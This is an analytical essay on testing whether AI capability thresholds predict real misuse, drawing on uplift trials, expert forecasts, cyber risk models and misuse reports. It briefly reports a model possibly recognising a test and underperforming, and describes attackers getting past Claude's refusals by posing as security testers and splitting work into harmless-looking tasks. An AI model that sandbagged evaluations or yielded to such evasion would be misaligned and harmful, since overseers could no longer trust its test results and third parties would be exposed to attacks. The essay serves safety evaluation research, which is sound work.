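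Release date is one of the hardest confounders to remove because capability scores rise steadily over time. Comparing models released in the same half-year helps, since companies often launch small and large models together. The direction of the bias is also unclear, because growing use of AI would make newer, higher-scoring models look more dangerous, while better defences would make them look safer.

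Whether a model's weights are open affects both the amount of misuse and the chance that anyone detects it. A developer also cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them, as Zhang notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

Zhang also offers a taxonomy that describes attackers more precisely than "novice" or "expert", using six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. A study could record these for each case as they were before the offender started using the model.

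With only eight misused models, researchers can't adjust for everything in the table. Splitting the 40 models by use and by date would leave an average of two misused models in each of four groups. Researchers should pick the one or two confounders likely to matter most and name them in the plan before they see the outcomes.

### Comparisons that could isolate safeguards

The cleanest comparison uses one model under different safeguards or access terms, because its capability stays the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are a candidate. Anthropic withheld Mythos from public release over cybersecurity concerns, according to Zhang, but made Fable more widely available. Researchers would first have to confirm that the versions they compare share an underlying model, and find out how the safeguards differ. They would also have to account for differences between the users. Customers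 given access to a restricted model are probably less inclined to misuse it than the general public, so it could have fewer misuse cases even with weaker safeguards.

A developer could remove that difference by strengthening a filter for randomly chosen accounts first and for everyone else a month later. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that when a person's characteristics fully determine a prediction, the records can't separate the prediction's effect from the effect of those characteristics, and that adding randomness to the prediction can make them separable. Staggering a filter this way would be reasonable for spam or petty fraud, but no responsible developer would delay a filter against biological weapons to collect data. The experiment would also measure only how well the filter works, since all the accounts use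 a model with the same score.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also show that a prediction's effect can be separated from other effects if the prediction changes in steps while everything else changes smoothly. Medical researchers use this in a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients just above a treatment cut-point with those just below it. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) develops a version for risk models that keep learning. Two AI models with nearly the same score should be about equally dangerous, so a sudden drop in misuse just above the cut-point would suggest that safeguards work. In the 40-model example, however, people misused one of the four models just above the cut-point and none of the four just below it, which is almost no evidence either way. Companies also blur the cut-point when they safeguard a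 model because they can't rule out danger.

Open-weight releases come closest to showing what happens without lasting safeguards. Zhang reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the company's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of its leading closed models on practical biology knowledge. Researchers could compare misuse of open and closed models with similar scores, although misuse of downloaded models goes undetected more often. The users differ too, since running a large model takes hardware and some expertise. And if developers hold back the weights of their most dangerous models, estimates of risk based on open models will be too low.

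When a way around a model's safeguards spreads before the developer closes the gap, researchers can compare misuse before, during and after. Some of any increase may not come from the failure itself, because publicity may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, and the developer may detect more misuse by watching more closely. A short gap is also unlikely to reveal severe misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates a complete safeguard failure with illustrative numbers. In the simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level because novices needed time to complete an attack.

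A study could rank safeguards by strength instead of treating them as present or absent. In December 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, covered 54 models' safeguards against biological misuse. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks through, which was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 24 tries on Astra and 11 on Neon. These rates don't measure how much misuse the safeguards prevent, because that also depends on how long attackers persist and whether the developer bans them first.

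### Checking for confounders nobody measured

A negative-control outcome is one that the supposed cause can't affect but the suspected biases can. For a hacking threshold, the outcome might be bulk spam, which even weak models can write. If flagged models had 5.6 times the hacking risk of unflagged ones and also four times the spam risk, most of the difference would probably come from popularity or better detection. If those biases affect both kinds of misuse equally, dividing 5.6 by 4 gives a corrected risk ratio of 1.4 for hacking. Researchers can't use spam to correct for safeguards that block only hacking.

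A negative-control score measures a skill irrelevant to the misuse being studied, such as translating poetry. If a model's poetry translation score predicts biological misuse as well as its biology score does, the biology test is probably not detecting a specific danger.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. Suppose a confounder is a times as common among flagged models, and raises the risk of misuse b times. The largest risk ratio that it could produce by itself is

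ab / (a + b − 1)

If a and b are equal, each must be about 10.6 to produce a ratio of 5.6. Epidemiologists call this shared value of a and b the E-value. For the lower end of the interval, 1.3, the E-value is only 1.9.

A figure of 10.6 is less reassuring than it sounds. In the example, heavy use explains the whole ratio even though it is only 5.6 times as common among flagged models, because nobody misused a lightly used model, which makes b infinite. Researchers should therefore publish the combinations of a and b that would explain their result, and discuss which real factors might reach those values.

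### Getting the safeguard effect from tests

If researchers can't tell from the records how much misuse the safeguards prevented, they can take an estimate from elsewhere. In *Treatment Drop-in*, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) recommend this for medical models and praise a study that used clinical trial results to correct for patients who started treatment later. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) explains that once researchers have worked out the expected outcomes without treatment, they can calculate discrimination and calibration in the usual way. *Prediction under interventions* (2023) covers treatments that continue over time, as most safeguards do.

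For AI, the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a method, developed with Clymer and colleagues, that could produce such estimates. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the threat. A red team, people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers, and the developer records how long each member takes. Account bans would interrupt the test, so a separate team measures how long a ban delays an attacker, and the developer adds that time to the results.

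The next step converts delay into risk. Clymer and colleagues multiply the expected number of attempts, the average chance of success and the damage from each success. The chance of success depends on how much time people put in. If someone can make Q useful requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take r/Q days. With safeguards, they take an extra E(r) days, so

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them

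Suppose 100 novices a year attempt some attack. Eighty give up after a month, ten after three months and ten after six. With an unprotected model, their respective chances of success are zero, 2% and 9%, so we would expect 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 successes a year. Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes as long as the work itself. Six months of effort then gives the same 2% chance that three months gave before. If three months is now too short to succeed, we would expect 0.2 successes, so the safeguards prevent 0.9 of the 1.1 expected successes, or 82%. With this value of e, a researcher who observed a risk ratio of 1 would estimate that the ratio would have been about 5.5 without the added safeguards.

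Researchers could also correct the AUC for safeguards. If the 14 flagged models had a misuse risk of 8% with safeguards and 43% without, each one that nobody misused would have had about a 38% chance of being misused without them. Researchers can randomly relabel those models as misused with that probability, recalculate the AUC, and average the results over many repetitions. This restores the difference between flagged and unflagged models but not the ranking among flagged ones, because every flagged model that nobody misused gets the same chance.

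Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes that safeguards only slow attackers down, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. The researchers also deliberately chose estimates that err towards making safeguards look weak, which is sensible for deciding whether to release an AI model. In a validation study, the same caution would make e too low and understate how dangerous flagged models would have been, so researchers would need a best estimate and a range instead.

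The calculation could also become circular. In Clymer and colleagues' method, the chance of success with an unprotected model comes partly from dangerous-capability evaluations, which the study is supposed to check. Researchers could pair the red team's delays, which don't depend on those evaluations, with success rates from a separate source, such as trials in which people attempt a harmless version of the task.

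## Indirect tests: human trials, expert forecasts and risk models

If researchers can't observe enough misuse to test a threshold, they can split its prediction into two parts: that higher-scoring models give people more uplift on a harmless version of the dangerous task, and that people who get more uplift do more harm. Researchers can then use uplift as a substitute for misuse and measure it in months, without waiting for misuse to occur.

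### What a substitute outcome has to satisfy

Medical researchers call such a substitute a surrogate endpoint. They might measure patients' blood pressure, for example, because waiting for heart attacks would take years. Surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. But in a randomised trial, more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

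In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, the surrogate must predict the true outcome, and the treatment must affect the true outcome only through the surrogate. The heart drugs failed the last criterion because they could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms.

For a capability threshold, the "treatment" is access to a higher-scoring model, and the criteria become three conditions.

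| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| People get more uplift from models with higher scores | Users don't know what to ask, or can't tell which answers are wrong |
| People who get more uplift do more harm | Offenders get stuck on something the trial left out, such as obtaining materials |
| Models affect harm only through the uplift measured | A model encourages more people to try, without making any of them more skilled |

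Suppose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with uplift, and uplift has a correlation of 0.5 with harm. If models affect harm only through uplift, as the last condition requires, the correlation between scores and harm is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Without that condition, it could be anything from −0.5 to 1, so higher scores might even be associated with less harm.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a harmless stand-in task should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks, which means a correlation above about 0.5, before anyone extrapolates from it to a dangerous task. They also propose checking the link between scores and uplift directly, by collecting trials of several models and fitting a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. Developers could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores and reserve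 human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. But trials are slow and expensive, and each supplies only one or a few data points for the regression.

Researchers could test the link between uplift and harm on fraud or ordinary hacking, but for biological weapons they have to assume it.

### The wet-laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI uplift in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The trial ran from June to August 2025 and offered each person 39 four-hour sessions, or about four weeks of full-time work.

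Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The AI group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

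| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence (main outcome, registered in advance) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Same, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Core sequence, post hoc model | | | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) |
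| A typical task of this kind, post hoc model | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but there were only nine successes in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells and succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates for growing cells was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025, against 0.059 for everyone).

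Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks. The model accounts for differences in skill between participants and uses results on each task to inform estimates for the others. This is why its estimate for the core sequence is above 1 although the raw ratio is below 1. For a typical task, the model estimates that AI access multiplies the success rate by about 1.4, with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. The analysis is post hoc, so it deserves less weight than the registered one.

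The AI group also got further into the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in DNA assembly. A researcher who judged that task by early progress instead of completion would have reached the wrong conclusion about which group did better.

### High scores and modest uplift

Models of the same generation were already scoring higher than experts on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio helped create, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. Anterola and colleagues report VCT scores of about 22% for human experts, 35% for Claude Opus 4 and 41% for GPT-5. Participants in the trial had access to Opus 4 from the start and to GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

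Newer models score higher still. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives scores between 48.3% and 61% on a related test about human pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. The experts answered only questions tailored to their own fields, so their test was not quite the same as the models'. The report notes that the VCT measures virology knowledge relevant to risk, not the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

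One reading of the trial is that the test scores were a false alarm, and several observations from Hong and colleagues support this. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while a novice has to work out what to ask and notice when an answer is wrong. For DNA assembly, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks.

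But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Only 6.6% of participants without AI succeeded, and at that rate the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Detecting a doubling of the success rate to 13.2% with 90% power would take roughly 350 to 400 people per group, about five times as many as the trial had.

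Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much uplift would be alarming, such as a fivefold increase, and then checking whether a null result excludes it. The trial excludes a fivefold increase, since the upper limit is 2.62 in both the registered analysis and the post hoc estimate for a typical task. It doesn't exclude a twofold increase, the level Anthropic set as a warning sign for its own trials.

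The models in the trial may also have been too early to show an effect. Models have improved since mid-2025, people have had more practice with them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Anterola and colleagues point to systems that pair AI agents with smart glasses and laboratory robots, which might help with hands-on skills that are hard to teach through a chat window. This argument is reasonable, but a defender of thresholds could make it after every null result. Researchers could test it by repeating the trial with newer models and stating beforehand how much uplift they expect.

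The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times better at this kind of laboratory work within eight weeks, but weak evidence about smaller effects. It also can't show whether higher-scoring models provide more uplift, because everyone in the AI group had access to the same set of models. And since the laboratory came fully equipped, the trial didn't test whether AI helps people acquire materials or set up a laboratory.

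### Other uplift trials

Anthropic's trials come closest to comparing uplift across models with different scores. Anterola and colleagues list the results for three models, based on the scores of participants' protocols.

| Model | Approximate VCT score | Uplift in Anthropic's trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 35% | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 38% | 1.97 times |
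| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 42% | Judged slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 |

People in these trials benefited by more than the best estimate from the wet laboratory, but the uplift did not keep rising with the VCT score. The trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall could be noise. Anterola and colleagues add that Opus 4.6 may have recognised that it was in a test and underperformed. Outsiders can't replicate the trials, and three models from one company are far too few for the regression that Vaccaro and colleagues have in mind.

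The results also fit a pattern in which AI helps more with written work than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer with or without AI models. One participant in the AI group described asking the model for a procedure, comparing it with the answer choices and crossing out the ones that didn't fit. The participant learned a little biology but nothing very complex. Someone could get many questions right this way without becoming much more capable in a laboratory.

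This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want every uplift trial to include a third condition in which the AI model does the task alone. If the model alone scores as high as people using it, those people may just be passing on its answers. That would still be dangerous if the task were to write malicious code, but it is less worrying if the real task requires manual skill.

Even a well-designed text trial may find no significant effect. The think tank RAND had teams plan biological attacks with and without AI models, and reported in 2024 that the models made no statistically significant difference to how viable the plans were. That study predates all the models in the table above, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's results.

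Trials also express uplift in different ways, which makes their results hard to combine. Vaccaro and colleagues favour dividing performance with AI by performance without it. When nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, and they would treat this as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. That rule could raise a false alarm in a trial as small as Hong and colleagues', where a single success in the AI group would have produced an infinite ratio if the internet group had happened to have none.

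### What experts forecast

Some researchers ask experts how much a given score would change the risk, instead of running trials. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters on the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year at baseline and 1.5% if AI models matched a top team of virologists on the VCT.

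Dividing 1.5% by 0.3% gives a forecast risk ratio of 5, close to the 5.6 in the 40-model example. However, a ratio calculated from misuse records compares what happened with two groups of models, while the forecast ratio compares two predictions about a future year. The forecast shows that experts thought a high virology score mattered a great deal, which explains why developers take such scores seriously, but it can't show that the experts were right.

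The forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of the models' virology skills. If AI matched the best virologists, it would probably have improved in other ways too, and more people would probably be using it. Experts may have included the effects of these changes in the 1.5%. The ratio of the two medians may also differ from the ratio a typical expert had in mind, since the expert who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

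Epidemics are too rare to show soon whether experts' forecasts of them are accurate, but researchers can test experts on questions that resolve faster. Hong and colleagues did this in a companion study, in which subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted how many participants would complete the core sequence.

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12.0% | 6.6% |
| AI and internet | 27.0% | 5.2% |
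| Ratio | 2.25 | 0.79 |

The forecasters overestimated how many people would succeed in both groups, and their error was much larger for the AI group. Their ratio of 2.25 lies inside the trial's interval, so the trial doesn't rule out their estimate of uplift. But their overestimates are a reason to treat a forecast of a fivefold increase with caution. Experts can also underestimate AI. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study did not expect AI to beat humans on the virology test until after 2030, although a model had already done so.

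A forecast that starts from a trial result is easier to check. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, estimates how much the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise under two conditions. The first is that AI increases the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The second is that a study of the operational side of an attack finds a significant effect. According to GovAI, the report's estimate draws on historical cases and comparable events, and six subject experts and five skilled forecasters gave their own estimates.

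Hong and colleagues' trial is relevant to the first condition because most participants were undergraduates and about four in five came from science and engineering. The AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than the control group's, with a 95% interval for the difference of roughly −10 to +7 points. Mid-2025 models therefore probably did not raise the success rate by 10 points, even though some of the trial's tasks were simpler than the real ones. A later trial could show that newer models do, but estimating the number of epidemics from that result would still depend on judgement.

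### From a score to expected harm

Risk models break that last step into parts. For each kind of attack, they multiply the same three quantities that Clymer and colleagues used for safeguards:

expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Anterola and colleagues analyze ten kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware attacks on large companies, where criminals take over a company's network, lock its files and demand payment. They assume that without AI there would be 50,000 attempts a year, and that half would succeed and cause $4 million of harm each, for a total of $100 billion a year.

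To add AI, they use a test in which a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues assume that AI leads to 10% more attempts, or 5,000 a year, and that these succeed as often as the model did in the test:

5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

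Only one of the inputs to this calculation is a test result. The same calculation gives $4 billion for GPT-5.5, which completed 2 of 10 runs, and zero for a model that never completes the attack.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide harm from cybercrime | $500 billion a year | Estimate from victim surveys and security spending; 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
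| Attempts without AI | 50,000 | Assumption, adjusted so that all ten kinds of attack add up to $500 billion |
| Success rate without AI | 50% | Same |
| Harm per success | $4 million | Same |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 10% | Assumption |
| Success rate of the extra attempts | 60% | Measured in the simulation; its relevance to real companies is an assumption |

Even the measured input is imprecise. With six successes in ten runs, the 95% interval for the success rate extends from 26% to 88%, which puts the estimated harm between $5 billion and $18 billion. An earlier evaluation of the same model found only three successes, which would halve the estimate to $6 billion. Anterola and colleagues also multiply the chances of success at each stage of an attack, using figures from an earlier ransomware model. This gives an overall success rate of 8.4% instead of 60%, which would reduce the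 estimated harm to $1.7 billion. They leave the discrepancy as an open question.

The calculation also ignores any help that AI gives with the 50,000 attacks criminals would have attempted anyway. If AI raised the success rate of those attacks from 50% to 60% as well, that would add $20 billion. But the model also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders.

Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year across all ten kinds of attack if anyone could use it. They still estimate $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulated attack, because most of the total comes from phishing and other simple crimes, whose assumed success rates don't depend on the test. They propose a threshold at the point where a model completes the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. By their figures, a model as far above that threshold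 as Mythos Preview would add only about 1.4 times as much harm as one below it. They anticipate this objection and argue that their threshold doesn't depend on the dollar figures, since the first full completions mark a real change in what models can do. That is a sound reason to pay attention to such models, but it doesn't establish how much more harm they would cause.

### Replacing single guesses with expert ranges

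*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses expert estimates, each with a range, for the missing numbers. It splits the number of attempts into the number of criminal groups and the attempts each group makes, and the chance of success into stages such as breaking in, moving through the network and stealing data. It then connects these quantities in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities pointing to it.

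The network starts from the hardest task that an AI model can solve on one of two hacking benchmarks. It uses BountyBench, which is based on real software flaws, mostly for the stages that involve exploiting such flaws. It uses Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, for stages that call for cryptography or creative use of tools. If a model solves a harder task, the experts' estimates for that level of difficulty replace those for the level below.

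Murray and colleagues first had to estimate how much ransomware there would be without AI. For attacks on small firms, they started with about 700 gangs that rent ransomware from its developers and narrowed this number down in steps.

1. They assumed that a little under a third, or 200, were groups of about ten skilled people.
2. They assumed that 40% of those, or 80 groups, attacked firms of the right size.
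3. They took from a published figure that about 40% of those, or 32 groups, both stole data and locked files.
4. They took from a survey that about 29% of those, or roughly ten groups, broke in through software flaws.

About 10 groups making about 200 attempts each gives 2,000 attempts a year, but plausible values range from 1 to 40 groups and from 75 to 500 attempts per group. The baseline therefore rests on both data and judgement, even though police and insurers have tracked this crime for years.

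Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how these numbers would change with AI. For each of ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They revised their estimates after discussing their reasons in a workshop. A computer drew random values from the resulting distributions thousands of times, multiplying the values in each draw, to get a distribution of yearly harm. Each draw used only one expert's estimates, so an expert who was pessimistic about more than one quantity could produce a very high total.

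The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chances of success, and their disagreement about those two quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the baseline without AI. Another gave the same answer at every difficulty level.

Murray and colleagues had too few experts for the other eight scenarios, so they had a language model play five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The humans' estimates of the total increase in risk were much larger, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

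With the best AI of late 2025, the modelled risk is higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large firms, it is lower, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The model has a more basic limitation for validating a threshold, because any link between scores and harm in its output came from the experts, who knew how hard the benchmark tasks were when they estimated the risk. Murray and colleagues suspect that showing experts all the tasks at once encouraged them to give higher risk estimates for harder tasks. They acknowledge that no objective data connect benchmark scores to the quantities in their model. The model is mainly useful for showing which beliefs a threshold relies on, so that critics can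 dispute a particular number, such as how many more criminals would try.

### Why biology has no number

Researchers can eventually correct a bad estimate for ransomware, because new attacks keep producing data. Anterola and colleagues tried the same approach for biological weapons and concluded that there was too little evidence for any numerical estimate. Sophisticated attacks are too rare to give a meaningful count of attempts. Nobody has observed how often such an attempt succeeds from start to finish, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Researchers could ask experts to estimate each quantity, but they couldn't check the answers against real events.

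The tests also cover the wrong parts of the problem. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Most existing tests measure the early, informational stages, and models already score near the maximum on some of these tests. Few tests cover the physical stages or those that depend on hands-on skill, and the researchers found none for delivering a weapon.

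Because the chances of success at each stage multiply, a gain at an early stage raises the overall chance of success. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through planning and a 1% chance of getting through the later stages, AI that raised the first chance to 100% would double the overall chance, from 0.5% to 1%. Better planning could not raise it further, so a large increase in risk would have to come from the later stages.

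Even this calculation may understate the danger if it considers only one route through each stage, because an attacker has several routes through some stages. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%. Anterola and colleagues say experts still disagree about how far this applies.

They would need a test that is relevant to the whole chain, that several companies accept, and on which models don't already score near the maximum. They would also need expert estimates, with ranges, of how much AI helps at each stage. RAND's study had a comparison group but judged whole plans instead of separate stages. Anthropic's trials cover most of the chain, but only for its own models. A consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the missing estimates.

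## What misuse records and deployment data show so far

Unlike biological attacks, hacking with AI models is common enough to have left a record. Nobody seems to have formally compared that record with test scores. Two search queries up to December 2026, one on a preprint server and one on the wider web, found no study that calculates an AUC or a risk ratio for capability scores against later misuse. Such a study may still exist, perhaps inside a company.

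The closest published work compares tests with other tests. Wang and colleagues found that models' AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Some of that agreement is expected because both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. General capability barely correlated with jailbreak resistance (0.08 across 21 models), and the safety of similarly capable models varied by company. If offenders prefer models that rarely refuse, a capability score alone may be a poor predictor of which models they will misuse.

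### Cyber scores and attacks since 2025

Scores on hacking tests rose quickly. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 solved 22 of 39 Cybench puzzles with up to 30 attempts at each, according to Anthropic's system card. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve all 35 puzzles in a subset on the first attempt, according to hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary of a later Anthropic system card. Simulated company networks were harder, but by July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take one over in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, according to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The institute estimated that the same attacks would take human experts several working days.

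OpenAI's classifications rose too. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the company first treated a model as High for cyber risk in February 2026, as a precaution. Seven months later, it judged that Astra had reached Critical.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is the fullest recent source on misuse. It covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them included suspected state spies, extortion gangs and a hacktivist, each of whom attacked several victims. Anthropic thinks campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

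| Period | Tests and company decisions | Misuse reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| May to August 2025 | Opus 4 solves 56% of Cybench puzzles within 30 attempts | An intruder breaks into networks, directing Claude closely |
| September to November 2025 | Opus 4.5 solves 89% on the first attempt | An espionage campaign in which Claude does most of the hands-on work |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | Opus 4.6 solves 100%; OpenAI treats a model as High | Spies, criminals and a hacktivist run largely automated campaigns |
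| April to September 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol take over simulated networks; OpenAI classes Astra as Critical | More such campaigns up to August, none with Claude Fable or Mythos |

Scores and misuse rose together, as a defender of thresholds would expect. But the number of users, the attackers' experience with AI and the companies' monitoring presumably grew over the same months, so we can't tell from the dates which of these changes mattered.

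Comparing models within the same period gives the opposite result. Anthropic found malicious hacking with its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but none with Fable or Mythos. The one case involving that class of models was illicit distillation (training another model on their outputs). If Fable and Mythos both rank above the other three lines in hacking ability, every line with malicious hacking ranks below every line without it, so the AUC across the five lines is zero.

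Differences in safeguards and use confound this comparison, so it doesn't show that high capability protects a model from misuse. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and put stronger safeguards on it, and offenders had less than five months to misuse it before the record ended. The report also describes only notable cases.

### Was the 2025 espionage campaign a miss?

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the case that comes closest to testing a particular evaluation. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations. It believes the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people picked the targets and approved the main steps. The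 group got past Claude's refusals by posing as security testers and dividing the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

We need to know which model the group used to decide whether the tests missed this, but Anthropic names only the tool. Judging by the dates, the model was probably Opus 4 or Sonnet 4, which came out in May 2025, or Opus 4.1, for which Anthropic (2025) published a system card addendum on 5 August. The table gives the May results for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

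| Type of challenge | Number | Solved by Opus 4 | Solved by Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| Cryptography | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| Insecure software on a remote server | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Reverse engineering | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Networks of several machines | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 58 | 31 | 25 |

(Even the total is hard to pin down. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, from the outside evaluator that worked on the tests, gives the same 31 and 25 successes but out of 48 challenges. Opus 4's score is therefore either 53% or 65%.)

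Anthropic considered the network challenges the closest to real operations, and no Claude model had previously solved one unaided. It nevertheless concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025), published that July, adds that Opus 4 had become much better at multi-step attacks but struggled to keep to a long plan when it met an unexpected obstacle.

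The case can't formally be a false negative, because Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) also noted this absence two months before the campaign came to light. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 because of concerns about biological and chemical weapons, so counting Opus 4 as correctly flagged would credit a biology test with predicting a hacking case. Anthropic's conclusion about cyber was also limited to catastrophic risk, which a handful of intrusions, however serious, does not contradict.

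The system card gives some grounds for a harsher verdict. It describes an informal ASL-3 level for hacking, at which a model could substantially help unsophisticated attackers or let elite ones work on a larger scale. A state-sponsored group that uses AI for most of its work and attacks 30 organisations seems to fit the second part. The card never states directly whether the models had reached that level, but readers would probably have taken its conclusion to mean they hadn't.

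It is fairest to leave the campaign out of a study's main table, because no cyber threshold existed, and to count it as a miss in a second analysis based on developers' informal judgements. The miss would be worse if the group used Sonnet 4, which solved only three of the nine remote-server challenges, all of them easy. Anthropic described these challenges as a way to rule models out, because a model without those skills was unlikely to help experts much.

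Elicitation probably explains the underestimate. The attackers built a framework around Claude that kept track of each operation and moved it from one phase to the next, while people approved the important decisions. This setup made up for much of the weakness with long plans that the July tests had found. The group needed few special tools and mostly used open-source software. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 with an expert-built framework on three simulated networks, but reported in the card only that it generally did better there than an earlier model.

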